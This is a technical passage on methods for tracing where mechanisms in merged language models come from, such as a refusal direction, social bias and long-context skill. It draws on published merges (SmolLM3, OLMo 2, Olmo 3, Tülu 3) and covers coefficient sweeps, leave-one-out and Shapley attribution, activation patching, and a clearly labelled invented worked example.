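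A researcher with only the base and chat models would find that 92 percent of the weights had changed. SFT alone would have changed 90 percent, and the difference is well within the normal variation between SFT runs. The researcher could not tell which 20 percent of the weights DPO had changed. Comparing the two models works better when reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way, kept 86 percent of its base model's weights unchanged.

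Averaging blurs the pattern further, because a weight stays unchanged in an average only if no run changed it, or if the changes cancel or round away. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, two runs with different random seeds each changed about 37 percent of the weights, and each run changed about 60 percent of the weights that the other changed. Together they changed about 51 percent, so an average would leave roughly 49 percent unchanged, compared with 63 percent for either run alone. The averaged update would still be much sparser than an SFT update. A researcher who has the SFT checkpoint could probably still recognize an average of a few such runs, but not tell what each run had contributed.

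Some merging methods also produce sparsity. If a developer uses DARE to delete 90 percent of the entries in an SFT task vector, at least 90 percent of the resulting weights match the starting checkpoint, so by this measure the SFT run would look like reinforcement learning.

The pattern may not be specific to reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes, and they also found it in SFT on selected answers of that kind. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes it to the usual 16-bit number format, which rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. Reinforcement learning uses such small learning rates that most updates fall below this limit. The paper cites a finding that training entirely in 32-bit precision removes the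 sparsity. A sparse change is therefore evidence of small updates and coarse rounding, which often accompany reinforcement learning but can occur without it.

Other features of the weight changes are no easier to use. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that SFT substantially changes a model's output head, which converts activations into token scores, and that reinforcement learning does not. It also reports that SFT models share principal directions of change while different reinforcement-learning models do not, so a merge has no standard reinforcement-learning direction to look for. Evidence on where the changes fall in the network is mixed. *Sparsity Curse* places most reinforcement-learning updates in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in almost every layer.

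Even a reliable pattern would only identify which weights a stage had changed. To show that a refusal feature depends on those changes, a researcher would have to undo them, which requires knowing the weights' earlier values, and see whether the feature disappears.

### Recovering the training data from the weights

A second version of the reply concerns data instead of stages. *WARP: Weight-Space Analysis for Recovering Training Data Portfolios* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a model's fine-tuning data came from each of several categories. The method, which shares only its name with Google's merging procedure, interpolates between the base and fine-tuned weights to create 15 artificial checkpoints. At each one, it measures how far a training step on an example from each category would move the model toward the fine-tuned weights. Categories that were common in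 the training data should give larger movements.

The tests used BERT and GPT-2 Small, two small, old language models, with 40 known data mixtures for each of four datasets. The table gives the average error in a category's estimated share, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Infer which individual examples the model trained on | 0.063 | 0.141 |
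| Best weight-based estimate without reference models | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| Best weight-based estimate with reference models | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The reference models are additional fine-tunes of the same base with known mixtures. Huang, Goyal and colleagues used them to train a small network that converts the measurements into shares. Without reference models, the method is still more accurate than guessing, but only slightly for GPT-2, and for BERT it is less accurate than inferring the individual training examples. With or without them, the method also needs sample text from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and someone studying Gemma 2 would have to guess that source.

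The experiments covered single fine-tuning runs, with categories such as news topics or review scores. Huang, Goyal and colleagues leave open whether the method works for models trained in several stages with different objectives, and they did not test it on merged models. If it did work on a merge, it could at most recover a blend of the merged models' training data. A model trained on equal amounts of refusal and mathematics data might closely resemble the average of a refusal model and a mathematics model, and a small coefficient for the refusal model might look like a small amount of refusal data. An accurate estimate could support the claim that refusal data influenced post-training, but it would not identify the run or stage in which the developer used that data.

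## Testing attribution where the parents are public

Some open-model developers have published both a merge and the checkpoints that went into it. Researchers can remake such a merge with one thing changed and measure the effect on the mechanism. They can't do this for Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

### SmolLM3 and its unnamed parent

SmolLM3 is a chat model with 3 billion parameters, and its released weights are themselves a merge. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) gives the full recipe. After pre-training, the developers spent 100 billion tokens extending the context length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, then about 140 billion tokens on general reasoning examples. SFT came next, followed by anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO. They averaged the APO checkpoints into a soup and combined it with one earlier checkpoint:

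θ_release = 0.9 θ_soup + 0.1 θ_mid

The developers did the second merge because the model had become worse at long texts. They traced most of the decline to the reasoning phase. Adding 10 percent of the earlier checkpoint brought the score on RULER, a long-context benchmark, back to the base model's level.

Hugging Face identifies the 0.1 parent only as a mid-training checkpoint with strong long-context performance, and uses "mid-training" for both the long-context phase and the reasoning phase. Since the reasoning phase caused the loss, the parent almost certainly comes from the long-context phase. The weights can settle the matter, because the soup is public and the coefficients are known:

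θ_mid = 10 θ_release − 9 θ_soup

The usual 16-bit format rounds each weight by up to about 0.4 percent, and this calculation multiplies the rounding error in the released weights by ten. The result is only an approximate copy of the missing parent, but comparing all three billion weights should still show which published checkpoint it matches.

If the match is the long-context checkpoint from the main line of training, the merge is an interpolation toward an ancestor:

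θ_release = θ_long + 0.9(θ_soup − θ_long)

The release then contains 90 percent of the weight change from each of reasoning training, SFT and APO, so the merge adds no new possible origin for any mechanism. If the matching checkpoint had extra training of its own, the release also contains weight changes from that training, which could be the source of a long-context mechanism.

For SmolLM3, Hugging Face publishes checkpoints from mid-training and SFT, as well as the soup and a long-context model. But the soup is published only as a single checkpoint, and it is unclear from the recipe whether its parents were separate APO runs or successive checkpoints of one run. A test on SmolLM3 can therefore distinguish between the two parents of the last merge but not between the parents of the soup.

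### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

AI2 merges models earlier in its recipes and then continues training the merged model. The table combines accounts from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and Ettinger and colleagues.

| Model | Merge at the end of | Parents | Main difference between parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | mid-training | 3 runs on 50 billion tokens | data order |
| OLMo 2 13B and 32B | mid-training | 3 runs on 100 billion tokens, 1 on 300 billion | data order and amount of data |
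| Olmo 3 32B | mid-training | 2 runs on 100 billion tokens | random seed |
| Olmo 3 32B | long-context extension | last 3 saved checkpoints of one run | up to 1,921 updates |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | SFT | 2 runs | learning rate |

The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, has fewer complications. AI2 saw no similar gain from merging its mid-training runs, so its mid-training checkpoint comes from a single run. Its SFT settings also list only one learning rate.

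All of these merges are within a single training stage. Later training starts from the merged weights, so comparing checkpoints still shows what each later stage changed. For example, subtracting the merged SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 32B Think from its DPO checkpoint leaves only what DPO changed. The merges do affect claims about individual runs, such as whether a mechanism depends on the higher SFT learning rate.

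### Tülu 3 and M2RL

Tülu 3 provides separate SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints on top of Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures whether chat models adopt features of the user's dialect. It includes Tülu 3 among ten open model families and treats consecutive checkpoints as one stage apart. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses Tülu 3's base, SFT and DPO checkpoints in a similar way to study cooperation in repeated games.

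These comparisons show no sign of a merge in Tülu 3, and there is some evidence against the most troublesome kind, in which a model from a different SFT run is averaged in. That would have changed nearly all of the weights, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left most of the 8-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged. AI2 could still have averaged several DPO runs from the same SFT checkpoint, or several SFT runs before DPO began, but researchers could separate the SFT and DPO stages in either case.

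M2RL allows a different comparison, between merging and joint training. In *To Mix or To Merge*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 14 million examples, then used reinforcement learning to train a specialist in each of five domains: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks. They combined the five specialists by task arithmetic and also trained one model on all the domains together. Samsung, where most of the work took place, released the checkpoints in September 2026 and suggests weight merging as one use for them.

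A mechanism that appears in the jointly trained model but in neither the merge nor the specialists probably develops only when the domains are trained together, like the secret-word ability in Zhou and Rodolà's oracles. A mechanism that appears in the merge but not in the jointly trained model may be a product of the averaging. Supporting either conclusion would take more than one run of each kind. *To Mix or To Merge* also counts distillation from the five specialists as a form of merging, but distillation passes on training data rather than weights, so a distilled model has to be tested differently.

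### When one ingredient stands for the merge

Even when the parents are public, researchers can easily compare the wrong checkpoints. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured social bias in more than 780 checkpoints, many from OLMo 2. They gave each model pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and counted how often it assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, this bias rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pre-training and changed little overall after that.

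The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models are merges of several mid-training runs, which AI2 calls ingredients. Yahia and colleagues used one ingredient to represent mid-training in each, the third for the 7B model and the fourth for the 13B model. But SFT started from the merge, so the step from the ingredient to the SFT checkpoint has two parts:

m(SFT) − m(ingredient) = [m(SFT) − m(merge)] + [m(merge) − m(ingredient)]

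Only the first part is due to SFT. If a mechanism was in the first ingredient and survived the merge but was missing from the third, it would seem to have appeared during SFT.

For broad benchmark scores, the second part is small. In Ettinger and colleagues' figures for OLMo 2 7B, the mathematics score was 12.7 at the end of pre-training, 40.8 for the third ingredient and 41.7 for the merge. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the third ingredient scored 63.8 and the merge 63.7. The finding that bias is broadly stable after early pre-training is therefore probably safe. The substitution is riskier for the 13B model, because its fourth ingredient probably had three times as much mid-training data as the others. Judging by the token counts, the 32B model's fourth ingredient did. The simplest remedy is to add the merged base model to the series.

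The other problem concerned OLMo 2 1B, which is not a merge. Its published base model should have been the last checkpoint of the third ingredient, but the files did not match. Yahia and colleagues compared the weight matrices of several checkpoints with those of the Instruct model. The third ingredient's last checkpoint had a median cosine similarity of 0.995, while the published base model had a similarity of almost exactly zero, as expected of networks trained from different random starts.

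Even claims about post-training as a whole fail if they rely on the wrong base model. Yahia and colleagues noticed the mismatch and used the right checkpoint for their analysis of mechanisms. Subtracting the default base model from the Instruct model would give a "task vector" that mostly reflects two unrelated training histories.

The 13B model has labelling problems too. Its published base is identical to files labelled as a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training and as an early checkpoint of the second ingredient, so at least one of these labels must be wrong. Three early pre-training checkpoints behave like untrained models.

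### Rebuilding the merge

A test should therefore begin with the weights. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes how the developers of a 35-billion-parameter model checked a merge of two parent checkpoints. They first converted the parents to a common layout and used cosine similarity to confirm that the parts corresponded. They averaged the weights in 32-bit precision, rounded the result to the parents' number format, and saved it. They then recomputed a sample of the merged weights and required them to match the saved file exactly.

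Outsiders can do the same with a published merge. Exact agreement confirms the parents, the coefficients and the method together, but high similarity is not enough. For example, OLMo 2 1B Instruct had a similarity of 0.990 even to a checkpoint from about halfway through the third ingredient. Some parts of a merged model may exist in only one parent. Occamy's developers copied such parts without averaging, so that parent's coefficient is 1 for those parts.

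If the two parents are available but the coefficients aren't, the best estimate of the first parent's coefficient is

α = (θ_merge − θ₂) · (θ₁ − θ₂) / ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The researcher then rebuilds the merge with α and 1 − α. If the remaining error is larger than rounding can explain, a parent is missing, the developer used another method, or the weights changed after the merge, as they did in Command A's polishing phase.

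### Measuring every parent in the same way

The next step is to measure the mechanism in the shared starting checkpoint, every parent and the merge, with the same prompts, layers and scoring. If the mechanism is a direction, it's best to search for one in each model separately, then also ablate the merge's direction in each parent. If a parent's own direction controls refusal but ablating the merge's direction has no effect on it, that parent refuses through a different direction from the merge.

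A measure that works in the merge can fail in a parent for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to test. Yahia and colleagues got near-zero scores for early checkpoints on a multiple-choice test of bias, partly because those models tended strongly to choose particular answer letters regardless of the question. SmolLM3's long-context parent may pose a similar problem because it probably predates the chat format. If it failed to refuse a request in that format, the failure would be weak evidence of what the checkpoint represents.

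### Varying the coefficients

A researcher who has the parents can repeat the merge with many coefficients. The two-weight toy circuit shows why this is useful. Let w be parent A's coefficient and 1 − w be parent B's.

| Situation | Strength | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents have the circuit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A has it | w² | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |
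| A switches on a circuit half-built in pre-training | w | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Each parent has half of it | w(1 − w) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| The parents have it with opposite signs | (2w − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |

At equal coefficients, the second and fourth cases have the same strength and the same weights. The curve distinguishes them, because one keeps rising as w increases while the other peaks in the middle. Thresholds in real networks distort these shapes, so a curve is evidence of the history but doesn't prove it. A peak between two parents that both lack the mechanism would still be strong evidence that the merge produced it.

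SmolLM3's published coefficient of 0.9 is close to one end of the range. If APO strengthened a mechanism, comparing the soup with the release shows how much the repair weakened it.

### Leaving out a parent

A leave-one-out test removes one parent from the merge and measures the mechanism again. Giving that parent's coefficient to the remaining parents shows what the developer would have released without that parent's training run. Replacing the parent with the starting checkpoint is better for attributing the mechanism in the actual release among the parents, because the other coefficients stay fixed.

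For AI2's models, removing a mid-training run changes the merged base, but SFT and later stages came after the merge, and their effect may depend on the base. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) gives an example with three branches of one model's mid-training. After all three went through the same SFT procedure, a different branch had the best average score than before. Researchers would therefore have to repeat post-training on the altered base to make a claim about the chat model. Adding the old post-training task vector to the altered base takes much less compute, but only approximates the result.

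### Leave-one-out and Shapley shares

Suppose v(S) is the mechanism's strength when only the parents in the set S contribute, with the starting checkpoint in place of the others. For two parents, the leave-one-out effect of A is

v(A and B) − v(B)

The Shapley share averages the effect of adding A over every order in which the parents could join. With two parents there are two orders:

φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)]

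The two methods can give very different answers. In the table, the strength is zero with neither parent.

| Situation | A alone | B alone | Both | Leave-one-out, A and B | Shapley, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% and 100% | 50% and 50% |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% and 0% | 50% and 50% |
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |

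When a mechanism appears only if both parents are present, leave-one-out credits each parent with all of it. Both results are correct as counterfactuals, since removing either parent removes the whole mechanism, but they can't be read as shares of a total. Shapley values always add up to the total change because they divide any effect that depends on both parents equally between them, although this equal split is a convention rather than something found in the network.

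Unlike leave-one-out, Shapley values also fail to distinguish two parents that need each other from two that could each produce the mechanism alone. In both cases, each parent gets 50 percent. It is therefore better to report the mechanism's strength for every combination of parents and treat the shares as a summary. This takes 2ⁿ measurements for n parents, so 8 for OLMo 2 7B's merge and 64 for one of Command A's six-expert merges. For larger merges, researchers can sample some of the orders in which parents are added.

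### Patching between a parent and the merge

Leave-one-out tests show whether a parent matters but not where its contribution enters. Cross-model patching, which moves activations from one model into another, can help locate that point.

Yahia and colleagues used it to compare base and chat models. They ran a sentence normally and saved the activations. They ran it again with noise added to the words for the group in question, which weakened the stereotyped preference. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation. The effect of restoring it is

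NIE = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence in that run. An NIE, or normalized indirect effect, of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. Suppose the preference is 0.10 in the clean run, 0.02 with the noise and 0.08 after restoration. The NIE is then 0.06/0.08, or 0.75.

In the cross-model version, the restored activation comes from the other model. This worked in both directions for OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, about as well as restoring a model's own activation. Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training kept the representation of bias from pre-training. The patches would probably have failed with the mismatched OLMo base model, and someone unaware of the mismatch might have concluded that post-training had rebuilt the representation.

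For a merge, the donor would be one of the parents. If activations from parent A restore refusal in the merge and those from parent B don't, the merge's later layers respond to something that A represents and B does not. If both work, the researcher should also try the shared starting checkpoint, because both parents and the merge may have inherited the representation from it. Successful patching shows that two models are compatible at that point, but not where the representation came from.

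Researchers can locate a parent's contribution more directly by swapping weights, removing that parent's changes from only one attention head or a few layers of the merge. If this weakens the mechanism as much as removing the whole parent did, those parts contain most of the parent's contribution to the mechanism.

### How much sibling runs differ

These differences mean little unless we know how much two runs of the same recipe differ by chance. Comparing sibling runs, which share a starting checkpoint, data and settings and differ only in random seed or data order, provides this noise floor.

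The three OLMo 2 7B ingredients scored 40.4, 41.4 and 40.8 on mathematics, so a gap of one point between a parent and the merge is unremarkable. Overall averages can also hide differences in particular skills. *Trajectory Soup* reports merges from two branches of a 2-billion-parameter model that differed only in the order of their data. The merges averaged 49.49 and 49.55, but one was better at mathematics and code, and the other at general and professional knowledge.

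Narrow measures tend to vary more than broad ones. Yahia and colleagues found that, across ten Pythia models trained from different random starts, overall bias scores on one benchmark varied by 3.9 points, while scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19.4. The physical appearance category has only 72 sentence pairs, so small changes can shift its score a lot. Runs that share a starting checkpoint, which these models did not, would probably differ less.

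Post-training runs can still vary widely. Kou and colleagues repeated DPO on OLMo 2 1B with 60,000 added pairs that rewarded replies in the user's dialect. The gain over control runs on dialect features absent from the added pairs was 0.090 in one run and 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027 in the other three. A researcher with only the 0.090 run would have estimated an effect three or four times too large.

The noise floor has to measure the same quantity as the claim. If the claim is about an interaction between parents, the researcher should rebuild the merge with sibling runs and measure how much the interaction changes.

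### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer starts two DPO runs from one SFT checkpoint, then releases a model whose weights are the plain average of the two results. Run A's preference data include safety examples, while run B's cover mathematics and general chat. All the checkpoints are public, and a researcher wants to know where the merged model's refusal direction came from.

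Rebuilding the average reproduces the release exactly. The researcher defines the direction's strength as how many percentage points ablating it lowers the rate of refusing harmful requests. The strength is 4 in the SFT checkpoint, 62 in A, 9 in B and 41 in the release. It rises steadily from 9 to 62 as A's coefficient rises from 0 to 1, so there is no sign of cancellation or a peak between the parents.

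The researcher then replaces each parent in turn with the SFT checkpoint.

| Contributing runs | Strength |
|---|---|
| neither | 4 |
| A only, at half coefficient | 24 |
| B only, at half coefficient | 6 |
| both, as released | 41 |

The release is 37 points above the SFT checkpoint. Leaving out run A removes 35 of those points and leaving out run B removes 17, which add up to more than 37. Run A alone adds 20 points and run B alone adds 2, so the other 15 appear only when both contribute. The Shapley shares are 27.5 points for A and 9.5 for B, or 74 and 26 percent.

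When sibling runs replace the originals, this interaction is 12 and 18 points, so it is not specific to one seed. The 2 points from B alone are within the variation between siblings. Patching activations from A, but not from B, at a middle layer restores refusal in the merge. Removing B's changes from only the last quarter of the layers lowers the strength to 26, almost as far as removing B completely.

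The researcher also wants to attribute the mechanism to the safety data, but recombining the existing parents cannot test this. Repeating run A without the safety examples and merging the result with B gives a strength of 7.

DPO produced the working refusal direction in run A, and this depended on A's safety examples. Run B did not produce a comparable direction, but it made the later layers respond more strongly to A's direction in the merge. Most of the 26 percent figure is half of an interaction, and the researcher never repeated run B without any of its data, so it would be wrong to say that mathematics and chat data produced 26 percent of the refusal mechanism. B's changes helped the mechanism at A's reduced coefficient, but the developer still weakened it by averaging A with B, because releasing A unmerged would have given a strength of 62.

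### What each result supports

In the table, X is the mechanism, and the parents are runs of one training stage with a shared starting checkpoint.

| Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The rebuilt merge does not match the release | "The listed parents and formula do not fully account for the release." |
| X is missing at the start, present in every parent, and survives the removal of any one | "This stage produced X, and no single run was necessary." |
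| X is in one parent only and disappears when that run is left out | "X in this release depends on run A." |
| X is in no parent but is clearly present in the merge | "Merging produced X from changes made in these runs." |
| X is in a parent but not in the merge | "Run A produced X, and X did not survive merging." |
| Removing either parent removes X | "X depends on both runs," with no percentages |
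| A parent's activations work in the merge | "The two models represent X compatibly." |
| The difference is no larger than the difference between siblings | "The test found no reliable difference between the runs." |
| Repeated runs without certain data lack X, while their siblings have it | "X in this run depended on those data." |
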